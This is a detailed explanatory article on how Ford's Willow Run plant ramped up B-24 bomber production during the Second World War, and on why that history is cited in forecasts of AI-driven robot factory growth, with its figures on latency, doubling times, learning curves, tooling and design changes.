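# Willow Run and how fast American factories ramped up in the Second World War

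## What was Willow Run, and why is it cited in arguments about robot factories?

Willow Run was an aircraft factory near Ypsilanti, Michigan, which the Ford Motor Company ran for the United States government during the Second World War. It made the B-24 Liberator, a four-engine heavy bomber, which Ford set out to build the way it built cars, on a moving line, at a rate of one an hour. Construction began in spring 1941, the first complete bomber left the plant in September 1942, and output came close to one an hour only in spring 1944. By the time production ended in June 1945, Ford's workers had finished nearly 6,800 B-24s there and made the parts for another 1,893.

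Consolidated Aircraft of San Diego had designed the B-24. With Boeing's B-17, it was one of the two main heavy bombers that American crews flew over Europe, where they attacked factories, railroads, harbors and eventually cities. The B-24 was awkward to mass-produce. According to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a short history from The Henry Ford museum, each aircraft held more than 300,000 rivets in over 500 sizes. American aircraft makers also had little experience building planes in large numbers. According to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the army's air arm, an order for fifty planes counted as large before 1939, and skilled mechanics assembled each one from the floor up, adjusting the parts as they went.

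The order for the plant came out of the War Department's bomber program of autumn 1940. The Air Corps, the army's air arm, grouped Consolidated, Douglas Aircraft and Ford into a pool to build B-24s. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official history The Army Air Forces in World War II, gives the first plan: Ford would make 100 knock-down kits of airframe parts a month, and workers at Fort Worth and Tulsa would assemble them. In spring 1941 President Roosevelt accepted a national goal of 500 four-engined bombers a month, and the planners roughly tripled Willow Run's planned output, to 150 kits and 200 complete aircraft a month. Ford also wanted the larger job. According to Jalopnik's *Ford Once Made A Mile-Long Factory To Build Bombers*, the Ford executive Charles Sorensen visited Consolidated early in 1941 and was appalled to find workers building bombers outdoors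 on makeshift rigs. That night he sketched a production line that broke the aircraft into sub-assemblies. The company then declared that it would build the entire B-24, and Sorensen made the promise of a plane every hour.

The plant was famous well before it was productive. A local history from the Ann Arbor District Library says it had 2.5 million square feet of usable floor, more aircraft manufacturing area than Consolidated, Douglas and Boeing combined, and quotes the aviator Charles Lindbergh, who called it "a Grand Canyon of the mechanized world." Reporters praised its size while it still lacked most of its tools and workers. When bombers failed to appear in quantity, critics called it "Will it Run." Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into waste in war production, visited in April 1942 and again in February 1943. In September 1943 the Materiel Command, the air arm's purchasing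 branch, seriously suggested that the government take over the plant's management.

The other reputation dates from 1944. The museum's figure of one bomber every 63 minutes is for April of that year, and over the whole year Willow Run produced more airframe weight than any other plant in the country. In its best month it produced half the airframe weight that the entire German industry produced in its own best month. The official historians judge the experiment "ultimately successful" but name the time it took as perhaps the strongest criticism of it.

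### The industrial explosion hypothesis

Eighty years later, Willow Run is cited in a debate about robots. The industrial explosion hypothesis is that, once AI can do human work, automated factories could build more automated factories, so that physical output grows ever faster. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note that the research group labels rough, divides the process into three stages: AI systems direct human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally machines do the building at a very small scale. The loop closes in the second stage, when robots can make everything that goes into more robots. If robot technology stood still, the number of robots would grow at a constant percentage rate. Growth speeds up only under the further assumption that robots become easier to make as factories make more of them; when they become twice as easy to make, the growth rate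 doubles. Nobody has seen such a loop run, so forecasters look to the fastest factory building on record, which took place during the war, when the state paid, demand had no practical limit and firms tried to go as fast as they could.

Scott Alexander makes the comparison explicitly in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog post about a scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI systems far surpass people within a few years. He calls Willow Run the most famous example of a fast industrial transition. Three years after the government's request, Ford was building a bomber an hour. He attributes this speed to near-unlimited money, near-unlimited government support, talented people in charge, and Ford's existing capacity to build and staff factories. He argues that superintelligent AI would have all of these, since investors would supply the money, rivalry with China would win government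 support, and AI companies are already rich enough to buy car makers. Because officials in the 1940s made the transition in three years, the scenario supposes that superintelligence could do it in one. Alexander is skeptical of the one-year estimate, but says he has only "vague heuristics" against it.

Other forecasters use the war in a similar way. Ben Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* starts from the car companies that switched to making planes and tanks, and asks how many robots today's car factories could make after a similar switch. In a comment on the essay on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, agreed that the war "seems like the right comparison" for a robot build-up that humans carried out without AI help. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, treat wartime mobilization as one case of a demand shock,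 a sudden, large rise in orders that makes producers expand as fast as they can. They are unsure whether robot production would grow faster or slower than wartime production did. Demand for a robot that could replace a manual worker might exceed any wartime order, but a wartime government can redirect whole industries by command.

Existing capacity is the one reason Alexander gives for Ford's speed that can't be supplied quickly. Money and official backing can arrive in weeks, but Ford's factories, foremen and suppliers had taken decades to build up. An industry can also convert a given car plant only once. Todd similarly writes that after the existing industrial base is used up, new factories would be needed and the pace could drop significantly.

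The war also fits the forecasters' conditions less neatly than their shorthand implies. The first condition largely holds, since the government provided 89 percent of the $3.84 billion that went into aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. Demand was also high. By January 1942 the War Department was asking for capacity to build 2,000 heavy bombers a month, when an estimate of October 1940 had put the industry's capacity for mid-1942 at 102. But firms did not work at full speed from the beginning. In the summer of 1940 aircraft makers refused contracts over profit limits and tax rules, and seven weeks after Congress had voted money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. Car makers kept making cars until early 1942. Willow Run got its contract and its design in that more hesitant period, so some of its three years may be due to the country not yet being at war.

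### Latency, ramp and doubling time

Willow Run has two reputations largely because people measure its speed in different ways. *Latency* is the time from the decision or contract to build a plant until its first finished unit. The *ramp* is the period after that, when output climbs to the *rated output*, the output per month or year that the plant was designed to reach. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* reports that new wartime assembly plants took an average of 31 months from the start of construction to reach full operation. The first acceptable aircraft came out after 18 months, and the ramp took the other 13. Latency would be somewhat longer than 18 months, because it is counted from the contract rather than the start of construction.

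Willow Run's rated output is hard to pin down. The first plan called for 100 kits a month, and the second for 350 aircraft a month, counting kits and complete planes together. Sorensen's target of a bomber an hour comes to 468 a month on the plant's April 1944 schedule of two nine-hour shifts, six days a week. How long the ramp-up took, and perhaps whether it finished at all, depends on which target one uses.

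Two further measures describe growth. *Doubling time* is how long output takes to double at its current rate of growth. The *annual multiplier* is one year's output divided by the previous year's. Under steady growth either can be worked out from the other:

doubling time in months = 12 ÷ log₂(annual multiplier)

An annual multiplier of 1.5 means doubling about every 20 months, a multiplier of 2 every 12, and a multiplier of 4 every 6. The conversion fails when growth is uneven, and output at a single new factory grows extremely unevenly.

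An invented plant has a rated output of 256 units a month. It finishes its first unit in the eighteenth month after the contract, and its output then doubles every month, to 2 units in month 19, 4 in month 20, and so on until it levels off at 256 in month 26. Its latency is 18 months, its ramp takes 8 months, and its doubling time during the ramp is one month. Its yearly figures are below.

| Year after contract | Units finished | Annual multiplier |
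|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 127 | undefined |
| 3 | 2,944 | 23 |
| 4 | 3,072 | 1.04 |

This plant would look like a failure to an observer in year 2 and a miracle to one in year 3. Projecting its output forward for another year, doubling every month, would give a million units a month.

The invented plant also shows why latency matters so much to the robot argument. Suppose buyers want 512 units a month. Another month of ramping up won't produce them, because the plant has reached the limit of its floor and tools. Someone has to build a second plant and wait another 18 months for its first unit. A country can start twenty plants at once, as the United States more or less did, but it still has to wait a long time before getting one large burst of output. In a loop where each generation of factories equips the next, that wait recurs with every generation, however steep the ramps. Denain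 and Rivière build this delay into their estimates, in which output cannot rise much above its existing trend until new factories come online.

### The learning curve

Output can climb because a plant has more workers and machines, or because each unit takes less work. The *learning curve* describes the second effect. It is the pattern in which labor or cost per unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output, the total made so far, doubles. In symbols:

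hours for the nth unit = a × n^(−b)

Here *a* is the number of hours the first unit takes and *b* sets how steeply the hours fall. Doubling n multiplies the hours by 2^(−b), whatever the starting n. On an "80 percent curve" that factor is 0.8, which makes b about 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200, so the hours halve roughly every three doublings. The 1,024th comes after ten doublings and takes 100,000 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 10,700 hours. Todd uses the same curve for the price of robots, and ten doublings cut his price to about a tenth.

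In this formula, the hours needed per unit depend on cumulative output, not elapsed time. In the invented plant, cumulative output doubles about once a month during the ramp, so on an 80 percent curve the hours per unit drop by about a fifth each month. Once output levels off at 256 a month, the next three doublings take two, four and eight months. The hours then fall more slowly because production has stopped accelerating, even if workers are learning as much from each unit as the curve predicts.

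The formula also separates the effect of learning from the effect of added labor. Between its first and ninth months of output, the invented plant raises production 256-fold. Hours per unit fall to about a sixth of their starting level, which accounts for a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 43 has to come from more hours of work, mostly by people the plant must first find and train. Most of a steep ramp therefore depends on hiring, even with a generous learning curve.

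Actual man-hours do fall as the curve predicts. At Consolidated's San Diego plant, a B-24 airframe took 24,800 man-hours in January 1943 and 14,500 a year later, including subcontracted work, according to *The Production Record*. On an 80 percent curve, cumulative output would have to grow a little more than fivefold to produce that drop. But a good fit would not prove that experience caused the drop, because over the same years manufacturers were also installing moving lines and precision tools, and these cut hours per aircraft whether or not workers learn anything.

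The figure of three years to a bomber an hour doesn't show how much of the wartime speed came from starting new plants, how much from raising output once they had started, and how much from industry that already existed. Existing industry may have contributed a large share. When the Japanese attacked Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorized after June 1940 had produced a plane, and older factories with new extensions carried production through the first year of the war. Expanding a running plant took about 21 months on average, against 31 for a new one. A forecaster who applies the war's growth rates to robots needs to know which of these sources of speed the rates reflect, because a robot industry could use up the world's convertible car plants in its first few years and would still have to wait for every factory it built after that.

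## How long did Ford take to reach one bomber an hour?

Ford took about three years from the ground-breaking on 18 April 1941 to reach one bomber an hour, and did not keep up that pace for long. Published accounts disagree about when construction began and what counted as a finished bomber.

### From San Diego to the first bomber

Someone from Ford had visited Consolidated's San Diego plant by 27 December 1940, the date of a letter listed in the Henry Ford museum's *B-24 Bomber Bibliography*. Sorensen went in January 1941 with Ford's president, Edsel Ford. Consolidated was then aiming for one aircraft a day. According to Sherman and Shackman's *Willow Run's Glory Days*, Sorensen estimated in his overnight plan that building one an hour would take a $200 million plant and 100,000 workers. Consolidated's president, Reuben Fleet, instead offered Ford a contract for 1,000 wing sections, which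 Sorensen turned down. Willow Run never employed half as many people as he had estimated.

Contracts followed within weeks, but at first they covered much less than Sorensen wanted. On 21 February 1941 the Air Corps issued letters of intent to Ford for B-24 production, according to *Chronology*, a dated list of events at the plant and nearby housing schemes. In mid-March Ford received a $3.4 million contract for sub-assemblies. Late that month 300 men started clearing a 100-acre woodlot, which is presumably why The Henry Ford dates the start of construction to March, while others date it to the April ground-breaking. Ford did not get formal permission to assemble whole bombers until October 1941, although the planners' spring schedule had already assumed 200 a month.

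The builders put up the main building in sections and sealed off the finished ones with plywood partitions, so that production could start before the whole building was complete. Some parts of the plant began work in September 1941, according to the museum, or in November, according to Sherman and Shackman. *Chronology* dates the first B-24 to 10 September 1942, but Sherman's own later timeline puts it in August.

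The Henry Ford's history of the bomber plant dates the start of construction to 1941, which is consistent with every dated step in the contracts. Some accounts give 1940, possibly because of a photograph. The caption to the museum's *Edsel Ford, P.E. Martin, and Charles Sorensen Breaking Ground* places the three men at the bomber plant site on 17 September 1940, before Sorensen had been to Consolidated and five months before the letters of intent. The photograph most likely shows the groundbreaking for a different Ford factory. On 13 September the Waikato Times (1940), a New Zealand newspaper, had reported Edsel Ford's announcement of an $11 million plant to make 4,000 aircraft engines. Time magazine also reported that Sorensen broke ground for an $11 million engine plant in Detroit before he had a contract for it.

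The length of the wait depends on where one starts counting.

| Starting point | Months to first bomber (September 1942) | Months to one an hour (March 1944) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorensen's visit, January 1941 | 20 | 38 |
| Letters of intent, 21 February 1941 | 18½ | 37 |
| Ground-breaking, 18 April 1941 | 17 | 35 |
| Permission to build whole bombers, October 1941 | 11 | 29 |

Ford took about 18½ months from the letters of intent to produce its first bomber at Willow Run, then another 18 to reach peak production, or 19 if the peak came in April. Measured from ground-breaking, it produced its first bomber about as quickly as the average new aircraft plant, but fell behind afterwards.

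### How many bombers, and when

The Army counted aircraft as it accepted them from the factory. ibiblio's *Aircraft and Equipment*, a section of the Army Air Forces Statistical Digest, lists 24 complete B-24s accepted from Willow Run in 1942, 1,291 in 1943, 3,991 in 1944 and 1,486 in 1945.

These add up to 6,792. Ford's total of 8,685 includes 1,893 knock-down kits, and subtracting them gives the same number. This Day in Aviation and other accounts give 6,972, evidently because someone swapped two digits.

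Monthly figures are harder to find because the Digest lists each plant's acceptances only by year. The Henry Ford gives Willow Run's output for January to April 1943. Sherman and Shackman add June 1943 and March 1944, and many accounts repeat a figure of 428 for April 1944. The last column below gives the Army's monthly B-24 acceptances from all plants combined.

| Month | Willow Run | All B-24 plants |
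|---|---|---|
| January 1943 | 37 | 140 |
| February 1943 | 70 | 202 |
| March 1943 | 96 | 243 |
| April 1943 | 146 | 300 |
| June 1943 | 190 | 403 |
| March 1944 | 453 | 930 |
| April 1944 | 428 | 890 |

Sherman and Shackman have 31 for January 1943 where the museum has 37.

### How quickly output doubled

Monthly output rose from 37 bombers in January 1943 to 146 in April, doubling about every six and a half weeks. Growth then slowed. Output reached 428 in April 1944, which means it had doubled roughly every eight months. The Army's annual totals give nearly the same result, since the rise from 1,291 in 1943 to 3,991 in 1944 implies a doubling time of about seven and a half months. The 54-fold rise in the annual total from 1942 to 1943 mostly reflects the fact that the first bomber arrived only in September 1942.

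The steep early growth is uncertain because Ford's monthly figures probably include kits. The museum says Ford built 56 airplanes in 1942, but the Army accepted only 24 complete ones from the plant that year. According to Sherman and Shackman, Consolidated and Douglas assembled most of the 56 in Texas and Oklahoma. Ford was still counting kits in September 1944, when its employees celebrated their 6,000th B-24. By the end of that year, the Army had accepted only 5,306 complete bombers from Willow Run.

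The national totals also make it very unlikely that Willow Run finished 37 complete bombers in January 1943. The Army accepted 425 B-24s in the last three months of 1942. The plants other than San Diego delivered only 41 in all of 1942, so San Diego must have made at least 384 of the 425, an average of 128 a month. If it kept up that rate in January, when the national total was 140, the other plants delivered about a dozen between them. Willow Run could still have finished 37 if San Diego slowed down sharply or the Army took weeks to accept the bombers.

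Output of complete bombers seems to have grown differently. The museum dates the 1,000th finished B-24 to 3 November 1943. Subtracting the 24 from 1942 leaves 976 for the first ten months of 1943, just under 100 a month. The Army's count reached 1,315 by the end of December, so Ford delivered about 315 more in the last eight weeks, or some 165 a month. By March 1944 the rate was 453 a month. On these figures, output nearly tripled in under four months, doubling about every two and a half months. This estimate is rough because Ford probably finished some bombers in December that the Army accepted in January. If so, output was higher at the end of 1943 and grew more slowly afterwards. Still, the figures suggest that Ford's output of complete bombers grew fastest just before the peak, and that the six-week doubling time of early 1943 applies to bombers and kits combined.

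Ford's own forecasts were much too optimistic over the same period. In February 1943 Edsel Ford told Truman's committee to expect 20 bombers a day before the end of the year, according to the Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943), which relayed a New York Times report. On 11 August 1943, with the plant still far short of that rate, Army Air Forces officers confronted the company over its repeated failure to meet production schedules. Even in March 1944 the company averaged only about 17 bombers per working day.

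### One every 63 minutes

The claim of a bomber every 63 minutes is accurate if one counts only the hours the plant was working. Sorensen thought of his promise in those terms. In a passage of his memoir that Strategos reproduces, he equates one Liberator an hour with 18 a day, which matches two nine-hour shifts. He also writes that the plant "came through on schedule", which overstates its performance.

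At 63 minutes per bomber, the line could not have run day and night, seven days a week, as some retellings say. That schedule would have produced 686 bombers in a 30-day month. All the B-24 plants in the country together delivered 890 in April 1944, and the plants other than Willow Run averaged 461 a month that year.

The museum's figures of 453 aircraft in 468 hours work out to one every 62 minutes, not 63. The 63-minute figure fits April 1944 much better, when the plant made 428 bombers. That month had 25 days other than Sundays, and two nine-hour shifts on each would come to 450 hours, or one bomber every 63 minutes.

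Sources disagree over whether production peaked in March or April 1944, but March fits the calendar better. The Henry Ford places the 453 aircraft in April, while Sherman and Shackman place them in March, and *Chronology* also dates the peak to March. Another of the museum's captions, The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*, supports the earlier date by putting Ford at the 63-minute pace by March. A total of 468 hours means 26 days of work, which in April would have required working a Sunday, while March had 27 days other than Sundays. Most likely, Ford built 453 bombers in March, at one every 62 minutes, and 428 in April, at one every 63, and later writers confused the two months.

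That is an inference from a calendar and a standard schedule. The museum holds Ford's production cards for April 1943 to June 1945, which would presumably settle the question. The Army's totals are consistent with both figures. Subtracting the other plants' 1944 monthly average of 461 from the national totals leaves 469 for Willow Run in March, 429 in April and 503 in May. The May result means that either the other plants were above their average that month or Willow Run's peak came later than reported.

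Ford did not sustain the pace throughout 1944. Two nine-hour shifts on every day but Sunday would have given about 5,600 working hours, enough for as many bombers at one an hour. The Army accepted 3,991, or one every 85 working minutes. Measured by the planners' rate of 200 complete bombers a month, Ford's ramp probably ended around the turn of 1944, about 16 months after the first bomber.

### The 650 a month that Ford planned

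According to The Henry Ford, in September 1944, as employees celebrated the 6,000th B-24, Ford planned to raise Willow Run's output to 650 bombers a month, or one every 45 minutes. The government then cut its order drastically because the war's focus was shifting from Europe to Japan and officials wanted the newer B-29, which other plants would build. Popular accounts sometimes report the planned 650 a month as actual output.

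The Army's monthly totals, which ibiblio reproduces, confirm that Ford never carried out the plan. In October 1944 all the B-24 plants together delivered 697 aircraft, and San Diego alone averaged about 200 a month that year. The national total fell to 567 in November and 469 in December, both fewer than Ford had planned to make at one plant. The planned rate, like the 63 minutes, counted only working hours. A bomber every 45 minutes comes to 648 in a month of 27 eighteen-hour days.

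Production continued at a reduced rate into 1945. *Chronology*, the museum's history and This Day in Aviation all date the last bomber to 28 June. Sherman and Shackman give 24 June, and the museum's caption to the 6,000th bomber says production ended in May. A late-June date fits the Army's count of 196 B-24s accepted across the country in June and none in July. The plant built four-fifths of Ford's complete bombers in its last eighteen months of production.

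## Why did the tooling and the design changes take so long?

Tooling took so long because Ford was making permanent steel tools for an aircraft whose design kept changing. Floor space was a lesser obstacle. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the country had nearly all the aircraft factories it needed within a year of Pearl Harbor. By then Willow Run had delivered at most two dozen complete bombers, and its engineers still lacked a full set of drawings, dies and fixtures that matched one another and the bomber the Army then wanted.

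### Redrawing the bomber

Toolmakers need drawings that give every curve, thickness and hole position, because a press repeats any error in the tool on every part. Consolidated had few drawings that Ford could use, because its mechanics adjusted parts by hand until they fitted and could often work from a sketch or a template.

Samantha Quigley describes how Ford dealt with this in an article for Warfare History Network, based mostly on a 2015 talk by Randy Hotton, a former director of the Yankee Air Museum near the plant. Hotton said that 200 Ford engineers worked in shifts around the clock, seven days a week, turning Consolidated's material into about five miles of drawings a day. Consolidated was altering the aircraft daily, so 10,000 of their 30,000 drawings were out of date by the time they got from San Diego to Detroit. The tools Ford had designed from those drawings were then useless,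 which Hotton said caused a six-month delay. These are round numbers from a talk given some seventy years later, but Ford does seem to have fallen several months behind its own schedule before it finished a single aircraft. Quigley writes that the first bomber was due in May 1942 and appeared four months later.

Sorensen had a practical reason for wanting to redo everything. In the memoir passage that Strategos reproduces, he explains that the California sun distorted Consolidated's outdoor assembly fixture so much that no two bombers came out alike without further adjustment. He concluded that wing sections made to uniform measurements, as Ford made car parts, would not fit the bombers. The wing order that Consolidated offered him would therefore have made little use of Ford's strengths.

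Ford's engineers also had to unlearn habits from building cars. Car workers could drill a hole in a steel fender slightly too large, or stretch it, and shift the part until it lined up. According to General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020), Consolidated's engineers quickly had to tell Ford's that aluminum aircraft parts did not allow this. An aircraft's skin carries part of the load in flight and passes it on through the rivets, so a loose hole weakens the joint. The same rule applied throughout the B-24, which had 450,000 parts, compared with 15,000 in a car of the period, according to Assembly Magazine.

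### Splitting the work

In his overnight plan, Sorensen gave each unit of the bomber its own production layout and estimated the time and floor space for every operation. According to The Henry Ford, his team eventually settled on 11 major assemblies, divided into 69 subassemblies. They then rearranged machines and work stations on a scale model of the factory, which was much cheaper than moving them in the real one.

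Dividing the aircraft lets more people work on it at once and gives each worker a job small enough to learn quickly. Only a few riveters fit inside a closed fuselage, but dozens can work on its panels before they are joined.

To build one bomber an hour, Ford needed special equipment, because each station on the line had about an hour to do its part. The museum says Consolidated's workers built a temporary jig, a rigid frame that holds parts in position, for each center wing section, and that this method took 250 man-hours. Ten people would need 25 hours to do that much work, so a plant finishing a wing every hour would need 25 such crews and 25 jigs in use at once. Ford's engineers instead built a permanent jig, with an overhead crane to move the wings in and out, and the work took one man-hour. Hotton gives different figures for the center wing, 1,500 man-hours at Consolidated and 6½ at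 Ford. The two accounts presumably cover different parts of the same job, since the savings are similar, a factor of 250 in one and about 230 in the other. Hotton adds that a single Ford machine performed 42 machining operations on the wing in 17 minutes.

A line of this kind is fast only when all of its tools are ready. Suppose, for illustration, that a bomber needs 1,000 different tools and that each has a 99.9 percent chance of being finished and up to date on a given day. The chance that all 1,000 are ready is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If each tool has a 99 percent chance, the chance that all are ready is less than one in 20,000. Real shortages would not be independent, but the calculation helps explain why a plant can have nearly all its tools and still produce very little. Ford evidently put a lot of work into keeping its tools coordinated, since The Henry Ford's *Bibliography*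 lists sections of the plant's records on "Follow up of Dies and Fixtures" and "Die Coordination and Repair."

This may also be why Willow Run finished its first bomber about as quickly as other new plants finished their first aircraft, but took longer to ramp up. Workers can make up for missing tools by hand when they are building a single aircraft, but not when they are building one an hour.

### Steel dies and soft dies

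A die is a shaped block that a press forces against sheet metal to form a part. Aircraft firms generally used dies of soft metal, such as zinc alloys or lead. A foundry can cast one in days, and melt it down and recast it when the part changes. But soft dies wear out fairly quickly, and the parts they form need more finishing by hand.

Ford preferred *hard tooling*, steel dies and fixtures made for one part. To make a steel die, toolmakers cut it from a solid block, harden it, and grind and fit its halves until they match. This can take weeks or months, and altering a finished die is also slow. But the die lasts through a very long run, and its parts need little further work. The museum calls the switch to steel the most controversial of Ford's efficiency measures, because people in the industry thought soft dies were gentler on aluminum. It judges that steel proved more precise, longer lasting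 and perfectly safe. Gear Technology, citing the Detroit Historical Society, reports that steel dies made it harder to change the bomber's design. Both can be true, and which matters more depends on how many identical parts the plant makes before the design changes.

An example with invented prices shows how. Each bomber needs one of a certain panel. A soft die for it costs $400, takes a week to make, and wears out after 1,000 panels, each of which then needs $1 of hand labor. A steel die costs $3,000 and takes twelve weeks. It lasts for the whole war, and each panel needs only 10 cents of labor. In both cases,

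total cost = (number of dies × cost per die) + (number of panels × labor per panel)

| Bombers built | Soft dies | Steel dies |
|---|---|---|
| 50, one design | $450 | $3,005 |
| 2,000, one design | $2,800 | $3,200 |
| 6,800, one design | $9,600 | $3,680 |
| 6,800, new design every 1,000 | $9,600 | $21,680 |

For an order of fifty bombers, a large one before the war, soft dies are far cheaper than steel. Steel becomes cheaper just after the 2,000th bomber, when the shop would have to cast a third soft die. By 6,800 bombers, about the number Ford finished at Willow Run, steel costs less than half as much. But if the panel's design changes every 1,000 bombers, steel costs more than twice as much as soft dies. The changes don't raise the cost of soft dies, because each one wears out after about 1,000 bombers anyway.

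The time needed to make dies makes the problem worse. At 400 bombers a month, the plant builds 1,000 in about eleven weeks. The toolmakers in the example need twelve weeks to make a steel die, so each new die would be ready only after its design was out of date.

Ford's experience with cars had given it little reason to worry about any of this. Sorensen's memoir mentions 10,000 cars a day, and at that rate a part used once per car passes 2,000 in a few hours. Willow Run took until early 1944 to deliver 2,000 complete bombers, and Ford built fewer than 10,000 bombers and kits in the whole war. *The Production Record* points out that car makers could also freeze a model for at least a year of quantity production, which no aircraft maker had been able to do.

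The table overstates the case against steel dies because a design change usually left most of the aircraft alone. The relevant number is how long each part stayed the same. A wing panel that never changed would have repaid the cost of a steel die several times over. The best plan would probably have been steel dies for the parts whose designs had settled and soft dies for the rest, although nobody in 1941 could have known for certain which parts those would be.

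### One change: the nose turret

The nose turret is the design change that best shows where the time went. Early B-24s had hand-aimed machine guns in the nose, and enemy fighter pilots learned to attack them from the front. To counter this, a new model, the B-24H, had a powered nose turret made by Emerson Electric.

A change like this went through roughly these steps. Reports from combat crews led the air arm to ask for better protection. Designers drew a new nose, and because a turret weighs far more than a few hand-held guns, they had to alter the surrounding structure too. Ford's draftsmen then found and redrew every part the new nose affected. Toolmakers altered the die or fixture for each part, or made a new one, and tested it. Meanwhile the line kept building the old nose, so Ford's planners had to decide which aircraft would be the first to get the new one and what to do with the old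 parts in stock. Workers at the affected stations learned new jobs. Since Ford's kits held 80 percent of a bomber's parts, the crews who assembled them in Tulsa and Fort Worth presumably had to change over too. Any further alteration before the work was finished could send a part back to the draftsmen.

The first B-24Hs left Willow Run in late June 1943, slightly behind schedule. Until then the plant had made the B-24E, an older design. Ford built 490 complete B-24Es and sent out 311 more as kits. By the time the model was available in numbers, it was outdated for combat. The Army used most of them to train crews in the United States, and few saw combat.

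This makes the plant's first year look considerably worse than its output alone does. Ford took about 18½ months from the letters of intent to finish a bomber, but about 28 months to finish one of a type that the Army would send to war in large numbers. The steel tools made for the old nose also had little time to pay for themselves. At the invented prices above, a steel die for a panel used only in the 801 B-24Es and kits would have cost about $3,100 with labor, compared with about $1,200 for a soft die.

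The B-24Es were still useful, because the Army needed training aircraft and Ford's workers were learning while they built them. But if the Army had refused all design changes after 1941, Ford would probably have reached high output sooner with bombers that, like the B-24E, the Army didn't want to send into combat.

### Blocks and modification centers

Aircraft manufacturers asked the government early on to freeze its designs. The Air Corps considered building its expansion around a few proven models, according to *The Production Record*, but American aircraft were fighting in too many places for one version to suit them all. Bombers needed protection from sand in the desert and from cold in the Arctic. Some B-24s hunted submarines and others took photographs. Radios and target-finding equipment changed faster than anything else.

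One solution was for a factory's engineers to group change orders and introduce each group at once, instead of altering the line whenever a new order came in. The aircraft built to the same set of changes formed a *production block*. Vintage Aviation News' *Setting the Record Straight*, an article on the B-17, gives 100 to 200 aircraft as the usual size, while Warbirds and Airshows' *WWII Aircraft Manufacturing* uses 25 as its example. Larger blocks let the line run faster but leave the last aircraft in each block further out of date.

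The right block size also depends on the rate of production. In the first half of 1943, when Willow Run was finishing fewer than 100 complete bombers a month, a block of 200 would have taken more than two months. At the 1944 peak of about 17 a day, it would have taken 12 working days. A fast plant therefore has to either use much larger blocks or change the design much more often, and steel dies suit larger blocks.

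The other solution was to make many of the changes at *modification centers*, separate sites where workers altered finished aircraft so that the main line could keep running. The idea came from a 1941 visit to Britain by General George Brett of the Air Corps, who found the British reworking many of the American planes they received. The air arm planned ten centers and expected the aircraft manufacturers to run them. The manufacturers were too busy, so the air arm turned to the airlines, which already had maintenance shops. The first center opened at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942, and twelve were operating by July. There were eventually 28, though never all at once, and the government spent $100 million on 21 of them.

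At first, the center at Birmingham, Alabama, mainly modified Ford's Liberators from Willow Run. According to Warbirds and Airshows, a firm set up by the builders Bechtel, McCone and Parsons ran the center, and the types it handled included B-24s and their transport and fuel-tanker versions. The center later spent most of its capacity on the B-29. At that stage it employed 8,000 to 9,000 people, roughly a fifth of Willow Run's peak workforce, though it built no new aircraft.

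According to *The Production Record*, a plane in these centers might need a dozen man-hours of work or many hundreds, with heavy bombers needing the most. Workers usually added armor, guns, radios or fuel tanks, and sometimes removed equipment that the factory had just installed. Updating a plane probably did not usually take as many hours as building it, although Warbirds and Airshows claims that it did in many cases. At their peak the centers employed more than 45,000 people. If each worked 200 hours a month, that makes 9 million hours, or about 1,100 for each of the roughly 8,000 military aircraft that American factories built monthly in 1944. A San Diego B-24 took 14,500 hours to build at the start of that year. Heavy bombers may well have taken several times the average to update, and the estimate leaves out the Army's work in its own depots. In Europe alone, two large depots with some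 28,000 men were spending most of their effort on modifications by 1944.

According to Hangar Thirteen, a site about the B-17, a bomber might be altered at a center in the United States, again at a depot overseas, and once more at its own airbase. Workers at Cheyenne alone modified 5,736 of the 12,677 B-17s built. The more often crews asked for a change, the more likely it was to be adopted on the factory line.

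Even late in the war, Ford deliberately sent out some bombers unfinished. According to Kassel Mission, a site about a B-24 bomb group, Ford's production B-24Ms, a late model, left the plant without tail guns, and a modification center added them. A rate of one bomber an hour therefore measures how fast aircraft left the line, including some that needed more work before combat.

The centers did keep the lines moving. The official historians think that before 1944 the Army could not have substantially reduced the burden of modification without unacceptable delays in production. In 1943 it tried to standardize requirements, with one set for Europe and one for the war against Japan, but requests still varied from theater to theater. The Army did not begin to risk making more of the changes on the assembly lines until the summer of 1944, when it was confident of getting enough aircraft. By the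 end of August it had agreed with the makers of the B-24 to do this.

### The Truman Committee's criticism

People in the aircraft industry had predicted much of this trouble. According to Assembly Magazine, skeptics warned that repeated design changes would disrupt Ford's lines and turn expensive tooling into scrap. Dutch Kindelberger, the president of North American Aviation, said of the car makers, "You can't expect a blacksmith to make a watch overnight."

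When Truman visited in April 1942, Edsel Ford and his team blamed the design changes for the delays. According to The Henry Ford, Truman was unimpressed and wanted finished bombers. In February 1943 he announced an inquiry into Willow Run and a Curtiss-Wright plant. The Evening Post's *Plane Production at New U.S. Plants* (1943) quoted his reason, that "there is virtually no production at either plant." The same report included a forecast by the government's Office of War Information that Willow Run might reach peak production within a year. The peak came about thirteen months later, so this forecast was much more accurate than Ford's own.

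The committee was inconsistent about who was responsible. Days after the announcement, members who had visited the plant blamed a shortage of workers and the design changes, and saw great improvement over the year before, according to the Northern Advocate. Ford's own explanation was similar. But in its 1943 report the committee was highly critical and found that Ford had built a production line too much like one for cars, "despite the warning of many experienced aircraftmen."

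In Hotton's very different account, the committee found no fault with the plant, blamed Consolidated for phoning in changes every day, and asked for a single plant manager with authority over daily operations. He says production picked up after that. His account fits what the members said in February but is hard to reconcile with the wording of the report. His point about authority is more plausible, because a plant can't keep its tools matched to the design if another company can change the drawings whenever it likes. Another Ford executive, Mead Bricker, had replaced Sorensen as head of Willow Run by autumn 1943, and output of complete bombers rose steeply that winter. But the B-24H was also several months old by then, so the new management alone can't explain the rise.

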